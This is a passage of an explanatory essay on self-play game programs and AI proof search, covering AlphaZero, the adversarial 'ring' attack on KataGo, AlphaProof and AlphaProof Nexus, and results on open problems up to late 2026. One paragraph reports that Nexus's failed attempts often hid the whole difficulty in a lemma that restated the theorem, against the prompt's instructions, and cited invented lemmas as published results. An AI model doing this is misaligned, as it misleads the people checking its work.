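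MuZero is the best reply to that prediction, although nobody presented it as one. It removed the simulator without losing strength, but it kept the tree search and the pattern-recognising layers, which Marcus considered the most important parts. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced search-based training with a method that uses no search, their program learned the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu based on AlphaGo Zero, also supports Marcus. In 2019 Wu reported training it with about a fiftieth of the computation comparable programs had needed, partly by adding features specific to Go.

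Marcus is right that these programs were not blank slates, but this gives little support to the ceiling argument. The rules and the win condition determine which moves are good, and everything else on the list only affects how quickly a program finds them. People's main contribution was a better way to search, which is what one would expect if search cost is the binding limit. AlphaZero still gives the ceiling argument some support, because it improved the guesses inside a search method that it did not invent and could not change.

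Marcus's doubts about generality have held up better. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, although the same method trains networks for both games. Marcus expected that such a system would need retraining for a board of a different size. Wu avoided this by training one network on several sizes at once, but the program did not work out this solution itself.

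### The distance to perfect play

A defender of the ceiling argument can accept all this and reply that the ceiling still exists. Programs have reached it in small games. A weak solution of a game gives the result of perfect play from the starting position and a way to achieve it, and a strong solution does the same for every position. Connect Four has about 4.5 × 10^12 positions, and in 2025 Markus Böck computed a table of the result of each one in 47 hours on a single processor core.

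In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced a weak solution of checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Schaeffer's program Chinook became world champion in 1994, but proving the result of perfect play took another 13 years. No later program can improve on that result, so the ceiling argument has come true in this one game, 48 years after Samuel's paper.

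The most ambitious claim since then comes from *Othello is Solved* (2023), which reports that perfect play in Othello, a game with roughly 10^28 positions, also ends in a draw. The paper claims only a weak solution, computed with alpha-beta search, which drops a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a known alternative. To show that a player can secure a result, a program must consider every move by the opponent but only one good answer to each, so in the best case it examines about the square root of the total number of lines.

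Even with the same saving, Go is too large to solve by search. The square root of 2 × 10^170 is about 10^85, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a game lasts about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's longer run examined around 10^13 positions.

Match results show that these programs do not play perfectly. In Go, the half point added to White's score prevents draws, so one colour must have a forced win from the empty board, though nobody knows which. In a match of 100 games at one minute per move, which Silver and colleagues reported in the 2017 paper, AlphaZero lost 19 games as White and 21 as Black to AlphaGo Zero. It therefore lost at least 19 games that it could have won with perfect play, whichever colour has the forced win. In chess, most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If they are right, a perfect player would never lose, but AlphaZero lost six games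 to Stockfish.

Simple endgames allow a more direct check, because computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. In 2021 Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on endgames with three to five pieces. It made mistakes, though fewer with search than without.

Andy Jones (2021) measured how the computation needed for perfect play grows with board size. He trained programs like AlphaZero on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, using boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation until play was perfect. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. If that rate continued, a 19 × 19 board would need nearly 300 million times as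 much as a 9 × 9 board. Jones also found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search during play.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

Elo ratings measure average strength against other strong players, so they can miss large weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These programs play Go badly enough that amateurs can beat them, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human.

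In the most successful strategy, the adversary lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds it from outside while playing elsewhere as a distraction. KataGo's network continues to predict an almost certain win until shortly before it loses the whole group. Human experts can learn the strategy and use it without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program based on KataGo. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training.

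The rules imply that the ring of stones is in danger, and a long enough search from the right position would find the capture. KataGo had not found it because it trained against copies of itself, and nothing in training led those copies to play this way.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained specifically against the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine and others tested three defences: a KataGo trained on positions that people had constructed to show the problem, a program repeatedly trained against new attackers, and a program that used a different kind of network called a transformer. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

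These programs therefore reach a limit well short of the closure of the rules. A repair that covers the cases in the training data does not generalise to the idea behind them, which a human player can grasp after seeing a few games. A 1980s-style program that stored a proof that such a ring can die would have had a rule for every case the proof covered, but no practical way to find strong moves in the rest of the game.

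### Consequences that were new to grandmasters

Chess players have studied the game for centuries, and the best of them know its rules completely. A program given only the rules could therefore teach them something only if the consequences of the rules can be new knowledge. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lists for positions from human games with those for positions from AlphaZero's own games, and found patterns of variation that appeared only in AlphaZero's games. They then searched for concepts, meaning directions in this space of numbers that separate one kind of position from another. They used a concept only if another AI program could learn it from examples and it was new when compared with the human games.

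Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles built around the concepts, which gave a baseline. Next they had a fixed time to study examples along with parts of AlphaZero's search for them. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, and all four did better than on the first set. The sample is small, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate learning a concept from getting used to the style of puzzle.

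A larger study of Go supports the same conclusion. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, the quality of players' decisions improved significantly and they made new kinds of moves more often. The researchers used a strong Go program to judge quality, so part of the improvement may be that professionals had learned to play more like that program. Even so, professionals who had known the rules since childhood learned something about the game from programs that had mostly worked it out from those rules.

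If premise 2 were true of people, the grandmasters would have known AlphaZero's concepts before the experiment and should have solved every puzzle in the baseline test.

### What carries over to other problems

Self-play worked so well partly because the rules of board games are complete. A short program can determine who won any finished game, and no fact about the world outside the board could change the result. Formal mathematics shares this feature, unlike the weather or the stock market, because a verifier can check a finished proof against the axioms.

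Simulation in board games is also fast and exact, so AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours and learn from its mistakes without doing any harm. MuZero searches with a learned model, which may be inexact. In Go the model was accurate enough that MuZero kept getting stronger with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in its training. In Atari games its performance stopped improving after about 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate there. A program that has to test its ideas on real robots or patients cannot search at this scale.

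The third advantage is an opponent that is always as strong as the program itself. When both sides play at random, each wins about half the games, so the program can learn from the start. Its opponent improves as it does, which keeps the games close enough to be informative. Nobody has to order the training problems by difficulty, as Minton did for PRODIGY. The drawback is that such an opponent never tries the strategies that a very different player would, which is how the ring attack went unnoticed.

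Problems without an opponent lack this automatic supply of lessons. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must complete a long series of correct actions before scoring any points. Random play scores nothing, so the program gets no signal to learn from, and MuZero finished with a score of 0, against 4,753 for human testers. Proving a hard theorem is similar, because a verifier rejects every incomplete proof, however close, and the theorem doesn't get easier for a beginner. To learn mathematics as AlphaZero learned chess, a program needs some other source of problems that it can solve about half the time.

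## AlphaProof and learning to find formal proofs

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a program that learns to prove mathematical statements. It combines a language model with the method AlphaZero used to learn board games. Sixteen months later, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explained how it works.

A program learning to find proofs has no opponent to learn from, as it would in Go. It also has far more possible moves, since the next line of a proof can be almost any text, while a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from.

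### Proof steps as moves

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematics together with a program that checks it. The user enters a statement, and Lean shows the goal, which is what remains to be proved, and the facts available for proving it. The user then enters a tactic, a command that changes the goal. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of proving that every natural number is even or odd. The tactic "intro n" picks an arbitrary number n, and the goal becomes to prove that n is even or odd. If a tactic does not apply, Lean returns an error. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

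Some tactics are large programs that run their own searches, but Lean does not need them to be correct. Each tactic must produce a detailed proof of its step, and a small program called the kernel checks every line of that proof against the rules of Lean's logic. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it cannot get a false statement past a correct kernel. AlphaProof can therefore try any text as a tactic without the risk of learning from an invalid proof.

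Tactics also change between versions of Lean's libraries. In November 2025 Timothy Chow copied one of AlphaProof's published proofs into Lean and got an error. In Eric Wieser's forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), another user explained that one of the proof's tactics had since changed, and Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, told Chow where to find the version that the paper used.

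AlphaProof treats a list of goals as a position and a tactic as a move. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. Some tactics split a goal in two, such as "P and Q" into P and Q. Only the longer branch counts towards the score, so if P takes three tactics and Q takes eight, the proof loses nine points, including one for the split.

### Where the training problems come from

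AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads the goals as text and, like AlphaZero's network, has two outputs. The policy writes tactics, and the value is an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs.

The network first learned to predict the next word fragment in 300 billion fragments of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate people from 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Each step pairs a list of goals with the tactic that a human author used. Both figures come from the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper. The original AlphaGo also began by imitating people. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves instead, but random text is almost never a valid tactic, so a random start would have given AlphaProof almost nothing to learn from.

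The next stage, reinforcement learning, needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. DeepMind collected about a million problems in ordinary language and trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate them into Lean. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the paper, this produced 80 million formal statements.

Many translations are wrong, since a statement can be valid Lean and still mean something different from the original. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit by Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, who found systematic mismatches of this kind even in miniF2F, a standard set of formal competition problems. Mistranslation does little harm in training, because the kernel checks a proof against the Lean statement, and the system can still practise on a mistranslated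 problem.

Some mistranslated statements are false, however, and no amount of search will prove them. AlphaProof therefore spends half its attempts trying to disprove the statement. Suppose the original problem says that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive x, and the translator leaves out "positive". The translated statement is false, and AlphaProof can learn from finding the counterexample x = −1.

The matchmaker, as Hubert and colleagues call it, does the job that an equally strong opponent does in self-play. It chooses which problems AlphaProof works on, giving "interesting" problems a weight of 1, undecided ones 0.1, fully proved ones 0.001, and disproved ones zero. "Interesting" presumably means that AlphaProof proves the statement on some attempts and fails on others. The matchmaker also sets how long each search lasts. A new problem gets 250 simulations, and the number rises by 17% after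 each failure until it reaches the limit of 16,000, which takes 27 failures in a row. The matchmaker sorts millions of problems using only AlphaProof's own results.

### Searching for a proof

The search builds a tree as AlphaZero's does, with tactics in place of moves. At each new list of goals, the policy generates six candidate tactics and Lean runs them. When a tactic splits a goal, the search first works on the part that looks hardest, because the proof fails if that part fails. When Lean accepts a finished proof, training makes the policy more likely to propose the tactics in it. At this stage, a tenth of the training data still comes from steps in Mathlib, and the rest comes from AlphaProof's own attempts.

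Stanislas Polu, who had also tried tree search on this kind of problem, wrote in 2024 that he had never convinced himself it was better than the simpler method of sampling whole proofs, keeping the ones that pass the check, and training on those.

One of the shortest proofs in the supplement shows what the policy contributes. Problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, takes four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

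(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof's proof has two steps. The first applies a theorem from Mathlib about weighted averages, which implies that aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls an existing tactic that searches for ways to combine known inequalities, and supplies it with facts about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. AlphaProof had to pick the theorem out of the whole library and guess which extra facts would let the tactic succeed.

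### Training on variants of one problem

The matchmaker helps only if there are problems near the edge of what AlphaProof can do. For a very hard target there may be none, and every attempt fails without showing how close it came. In such cases AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, which means it keeps training while it works on the target. It generates variants of the problem, millions of them in the hardest cases, tries to prove or disprove them, and learns from each success until it can solve the original.

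Problem 2 of the 2024 Olympiad, for example, asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. For a = 1 and b = 2 it alternates between 3 and 1, so that pair fails. The only pair that works is (1, 1), which always gives 2. One natural variant is the case a = b. Both numbers are then aⁿ + a, so their greatest common divisor is also aⁿ + a, which keeps growing unless a is 1. Another variant fixes a = 1 and leaves b free. Each is much easier than the full problem, and solving it gives practice with the same expressions.

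The full proof uses remainders after division by ab + 1. For infinitely many n, ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, so it must divide the constant value of their greatest common divisor. For infinitely many other n, aⁿ leaves remainder 1, so ab + 1 must also divide b + 1, which is possible only if a is 1. The same argument with a and b exchanged gives b = 1.

AlphaProof found this argument but wrote it strangely. Floris van Doorn, a Lean developer, noticed that the proof begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, although the first case contains all of the substantive argument and the second is trivial. Others in Wieser's earlier thread, *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), compared this to the pointless moves AlphaGo played once a win was secure. Kim Morrison, another Lean developer, took the odd style as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against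 Lean than from reading human proofs.

Test-time training adds no axioms and, at that stage, no human examples of how to solve the problem. It is symbol-level learning in Dietterich's sense, aimed at a single question. The search for each statement starts at 125 simulations and doubles after every failure, so it reaches 16,000 after seven failures, compared with 27 in the main training.

### The 2024 Olympiad

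Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get six problems, each worth seven points, and two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind program, solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave the four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. AlphaProof earned 21 of those points. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) puts the total at the top of the silver range. Gold began at 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it.

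AlphaProof's three solutions included Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. It had much more time than they did. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) reports that some solutions took more than 60 hours and quotes Gowers as saying that human competitors would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time per problem.

Mathematicians disagreed about how much insight the proofs contained. Gowers called one of the constructions non-obvious and "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, a blog post that went through the proofs, found the proof of Problem 6 less impressive than its reputation. The problem concerns functions that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of numbers, and the task is to show that f(r) + f(−r) can take at most two different values. Human solutions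 first prove general facts, such as that f never gives two numbers the same value, and build on them. AlphaProof's proof seems to establish nothing general about f and works through a very long list of cases. Lemmata also found that o4-mini-high, a general language model from OpenAI, could solve Problem 2 informally after a hint to consider ab + 1. Like DeJong and Mooney's "try tungsten", the hint removed most of the search.

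Problem 5, one of the two that AlphaProof failed to solve, has a snail crossing a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns in which hidden monsters block some squares. The snail returns to the start whenever it meets a monster, and contestants have to find the fewest attempts that guarantee a crossing. People easily understand what a strategy for the snail is, but in Lean someone has to define it as a function that takes the attempts so far and the monsters found, and returns the next path. Lemmata reports that the DeepMind team needed more than a day just to state the problem in Lean.

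After AlphaProof, a version of Gemini scored 35 points at the July 2025 Olympiad without using Lean, as users noted in Kunvar Thaman's thread *gdm claims gold medal* (2025). Its proofs had to convince human readers because no kernel checked them.

### What more computation bought

The best evidence on search cost is a table in the supplement. Hubert and colleagues ran AlphaProof on past problems from the IMO and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, with four compute budgets per problem, measured in TPU-days. A TPU-day is one day of work by one of Google's AI chips.

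| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
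| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

The largest budget is 720,000 minutes, which is 360,000 times the smallest. The axioms are the same in every column. People have solved all these contest problems, so each one has a proof in Lean if its translation is correct. The axioms would therefore limit the score only at 100%. AlphaProof is well below that in every subject, and its failures come from the amount of computation that search requires.

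One participant in the 2024 forum thread made an old version of the ceiling argument, quoting the French mathematician Henri Poincaré as saying that no theorem can be new unless its proof uses a new axiom. By that standard the proof of Problem 6 contains nothing new, yet 604 of the 609 contestants, who had the same axioms, did not find a proof.

The table shows much less encouraging gains from extra computation. The solve rate rose by 27.8 percentage points in IMO algebra and 9.1 in combinatorics, or about five points and less than two points, respectively, for each tenfold increase in computation. The last two combinatorics figures are consistent with a set of 74 problems, of which AlphaProof would have solved 13 with 50 TPU-days per problem and 15 with 500.

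Such small returns are expected when search cost is the limit, because the search grows exponentially with the length of the proof. At five points per tenfold increase in compute, solving the remaining 27.4% of algebra problems would take roughly another 300,000-fold increase, or about 400,000 TPU-years per problem. This estimate is probably too low, because the unsolved problems are likely to be the hardest. Generating AlphaZero's chess training games took about five TPU-years on older chips, and 500 TPU-days for one problem is more than a quarter of that. Chen and Jiang compare systems on this scale to the equipment of a national laboratory.

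The first two columns use tree search with a fixed network, and the last two add test-time reinforcement learning, so the table can't separate the effect of the new method from that of the extra computation. The biggest gain in IMO algebra, 14.8 points, came with the change of method. The Putnam geometry rate fell from 39.5% to 30.0%, although that category seems small enough for a single problem to move the rate by several points.

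Training on the main set of problems happened before any of these tests, and the budgets don't include the compute it used. AlphaProof solved 44.8% of the algebra problems in two minutes each, which it could not have done without that training. The table doesn't include a less trained version of the network, so unlike Jones's experiments with Hex, it doesn't show how much search a given amount of training replaces.

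Two features of the tests may inflate the results. In the sample Putnam proofs in the supplement, the formal statement already contains the answer, such as 3π/8 for the value of an integral. The text the network first learned from may also have included published solutions to old problems, though the 2024 Olympiad problems were new. Neither feature would explain why the rates rise with the budget, since both apply equally at every level.

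### What people and other models supplied

Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) described AlphaProof as teaching itself "without human intervention". That is accurate for the loop in which AlphaProof attempts problems and learns from the proofs, but people and another AI system provided most of what surrounds that loop.

People wrote the original million problems, and their choice of problems was valuable. Almost everything that follows from the axioms is dull, whereas competition problems are short to state, hard but possible to solve, and related to one another. One forum participant pointed out that a system in the true spirit of AlphaZero would receive only the Lean library and look for theorems by itself. AlphaProof instead trained on the kind of problem it would later face.

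AlphaProof got definitions, theorems and 300,000 example proof steps from Mathlib. For the contest, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. Google has also published its collection of past Olympiad problems, some of them adapted from other people's collections. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* notes that the English copies of the questions often contradict each other.

Four of the six problems in 2024 asked for an answer as well as a proof, and AlphaProof can only prove or disprove a definite statement. The team therefore had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers, using Python and some human-written examples, according to a passage from the paper that a user quoted in Wieser's 2025 thread. The right answer was among them for all four problems, including the snail problem, so AlphaProof failed on that one because it could not find a proof.

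None of these contributions added an axiom to Lean's logic. A definition is an abbreviation, a theorem in Mathlib already follows from the axioms, and a candidate answer is something to test. If knowledge means the deductive closure of the axioms, the contributions gave AlphaProof no new knowledge, but without them it would have had no training problems and no way to begin. They indicated which of the possible statements deserved attention, as the labels that people gave to Soar did.

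This dependence limits where the method can be applied next. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, argued in the 2024 thread that Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques. In his own field, he wrote, even the statements of the interesting conjectures were "well beyond Lean", because nobody had yet written the definitions they rely on. Chen and Jiang call this a paradox, since the AI needs formal mathematics to learn from and people have to do much of the work of producing it.

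## Open mathematical problems settled by AI

The Olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved were new to AlphaProof, but the people who set them already had solutions. A result is new to humanity only if nobody had derived it before. The ceiling argument has a stricter condition, that a result is new only if it lies outside the deductive closure of the axioms. In 2026 AI systems settled many open mathematical problems, and these results help distinguish the three senses of "new".

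Finding out whether a result is new can take some work. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of them, Problem 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the Olympiad. Another, Problem 728, was open but minor and could be solved with known methods. A different project ran an AI system on 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open and reported 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions the system found in the literature, and nobody had checked that all 700 were open.

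### AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof Nexus gives better evidence because Google DeepMind ran it on a fixed list of problems and counted the failures. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. The user supplies a theorem in Lean with a placeholder where the proof should be. Lean can check a half-finished proof that still contains placeholders. The system may edit only the parts of the file the user has marked, and it succeeds when no placeholders remain.

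The team built four designs:

- In the basic design, several copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately. Each writes part of a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If a session ends without a proof, the model adds a note on what it learned, and the next session starts from there.
- The second design also lets the model send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.
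- In the third, the copies share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can't tell which unfinished proof is closest to success, so a cheaper model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into Elo ratings and uses a formula like AlphaZero's to decide which proof to work on next.
- The full design combines AlphaProof with the shared pool.

Problem 125, which dates from 1996, is an example of the full design in use. One list contains the numbers whose base 3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and another contains the numbers whose base 4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether the sums of one number from each list always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, once N is large. Gemini guessed that they do not and split the proof into four claims. AlphaProof proved three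 and failed on the fourth, which contained the main difficulty.

Gemini then split that claim too, using places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3^5 is 243 and 4^4 is 256. Numbers on the first list are at most 121 or at least 243, and those on the second are at most 85 or at least 256, so none of the numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum. Similar gaps recur at ever larger scales, and the finished proof uses them to show that the share of whole numbers that are sums falls below any fixed positive level. AlphaProof proved the smaller claims in less than three minutes.

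The full design tried all 353 Erdős problems that had a statement in Lean and solved nine, each for a few hundred dollars of computing, not counting the cost of the 344 failures. Two of the nine are parts of a question from 1970. Two others are variants of the listed problems, and one of those variants did not come from Erdős. Perlavisión's *De Google DeepMind, llega una IA para las matemáticas* reports that *Science* has since covered the system and that some mathematicians consider several of the solutions already known or reformulated.

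The team later ran all four designs on the nine solved problems, and the basic design also solved all nine. The full design was two to five times cheaper than the basic one on Problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on most of the others. AlphaProof by itself solved none, and neither did the basic design with smaller Gemini models. Because the team picked problems that the full design had already solved, the comparison can't show whether the basic design would have solved others that the full one missed. It does show that a good general language model with Lean's feedback can find proofs that AlphaProof's specialised search could not.

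Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined a sample of the failures. The best unfinished proofs often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, despite instructions not to in the prompt. Others relied on lemmas the model had invented and presented as published results.

Mathematicians also used the system on their own research. It settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about fifteen years, and found new settings for an optimisation algorithm that gave a stronger guarantee of how fast it converges. It also proved a graph theory conjecture generated in 1996 by the program Graffiti. The system first solved an unintended version of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, people stated it in Lean, and the system proved that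 it worked.

### What a larger budget buys

The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) records sequences of whole numbers along with conjectures about them. Nexus proved 44 of 492 such conjectures. In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 to general language models with a few simple tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of them. The models' average cost per success was $6 to $10, about the same as for Nexus, though Nexus used an older model.

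Adamczewski then raised the limit to $200 on a random sample of 100 conjectures, and Claude Fable 5 settled 44. The share settled rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear sign of levelling off. If that rate continued, settling the other 56 would require a limit of roughly $80 million per conjecture. AlphaProof's results on Olympiad problems also improved by only a few points for each tenfold increase.

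Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to search did not raise their scores. This suggests that a lack of known facts was not limiting them, though it doesn't show that the literature is useless, since they had probably been trained on many of the papers. Most of these conjectures have had little attention from people. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Many of the proofs are therefore new partly because few people had looked for them.

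Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), at Meta and several universities, reached similar conclusions in *h1* with a program that keeps a single model working on a proof. Lean checks every edit, and when a submitted proof fails, the model summarizes its progress and mistakes and continues from the summary. On five of the Erdős problems, h1 got better results than the full version of Nexus for less money, using the same Gemini model.

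h1 was also tested on 100 research conjectures that people had already solved. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it needed a limit of $25 per problem to solve 66 of them. With OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved the same number with a limit under $9. The axioms and the loop were the same in both cases, so a better policy cut the required limit by almost two thirds.

| System | Problems | Attempted | Settled |
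|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus, full design | Erdős problems | 353 | 9 |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | Open problems of several kinds | 236 | 8 |
| Nexus, full design | OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, $50 limit | OEIS conjectures | 492 | 147 |
| Claude Fable 5, $200 limit | Sample of OEIS conjectures | 100 | 44 |

Some of these successes may come from mistakes in the Lean statements. For example, the Poincaré conjecture is a proven theorem, but h1 disproved a Lean version of it that was missing a hypothesis. People reviewed the proofs from Nexus for such errors, but Adamczewski did not recheck the statements.

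### OpenAI's results

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the largest number grows barely faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had disproved the conjecture. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes the model as a forthcoming general-purpose one and quotes the mathematician Ken Ono calling the result an "exciting development".

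People rather than Lean checked the proof. According to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*, OpenAI asked Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom and Timothy Gowers to review it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that outside mathematicians simplified the argument, and that experts had missed its construction. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, Gowers calls it "a milestone in AI mathematics". Unlike many of the later results, this one therefore has a proof that specialists have worked through and understood.

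On 1 August OpenAI presented results on ten more problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Adamczewski lists them based on the company's own announcement, so they are weaker evidence than the unit-distance result.

In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. OpenAI's version includes an outside force acting on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on the same day about breakdown in related equations. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked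 for Anthropic. The researcher called the allegations false.

Mathematicians were more sceptical of this claim than of the later Riemann proof. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, which relays a BBC report from early December, mentions complaints that OpenAI had relied on earlier work more than it admitted. The BBC also found that researchers were not yet as confident in the proof.

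On 6 October OpenAI released about 700 more proofs from the same unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that many, but not all, have a Lean version, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish them. Perlavisión reports that some mathematicians feared a "slopocalypse", a flood of proofs that are of little use and hard to check. A Lean version removes most doubt about whether a proof is correct, but the result may still be uninteresting.

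OpenAI published further papers on 24 November. The mathematician Gil Kalai, as cited by AIAIAI.FYI's news aggregator *Math*, said that they settle several well-known questions in combinatorics and optimisation. *Math* also relays a Scientific American report about a proof, not yet fully verified at the time, of the exact exponent for matrix multiplication. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size.

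### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. The conjecture is that all the function's zeros, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. If it is true, the formula that estimates how many primes there are below a given number has the smallest possible error.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, which he said he had written with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations. He credits Claude with determining how many transformations the proof needs, and says he is not yet an expert in the parts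 Claude worked out.

Lean can confirm that a file proves the statement at the top, but people have to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities did this within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which certifies that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". They ran several independent checkers on a copy of the proof that could not execute hidden code.

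unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two comparison tools matched the statement to Mathlib's existing definition, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found the main theorems to use only Lean's three standard axioms. The library also proves a generalised version for a family of related functions, Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all the functions that mathematicians have in mind. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, and that the finished ones had found no errors.

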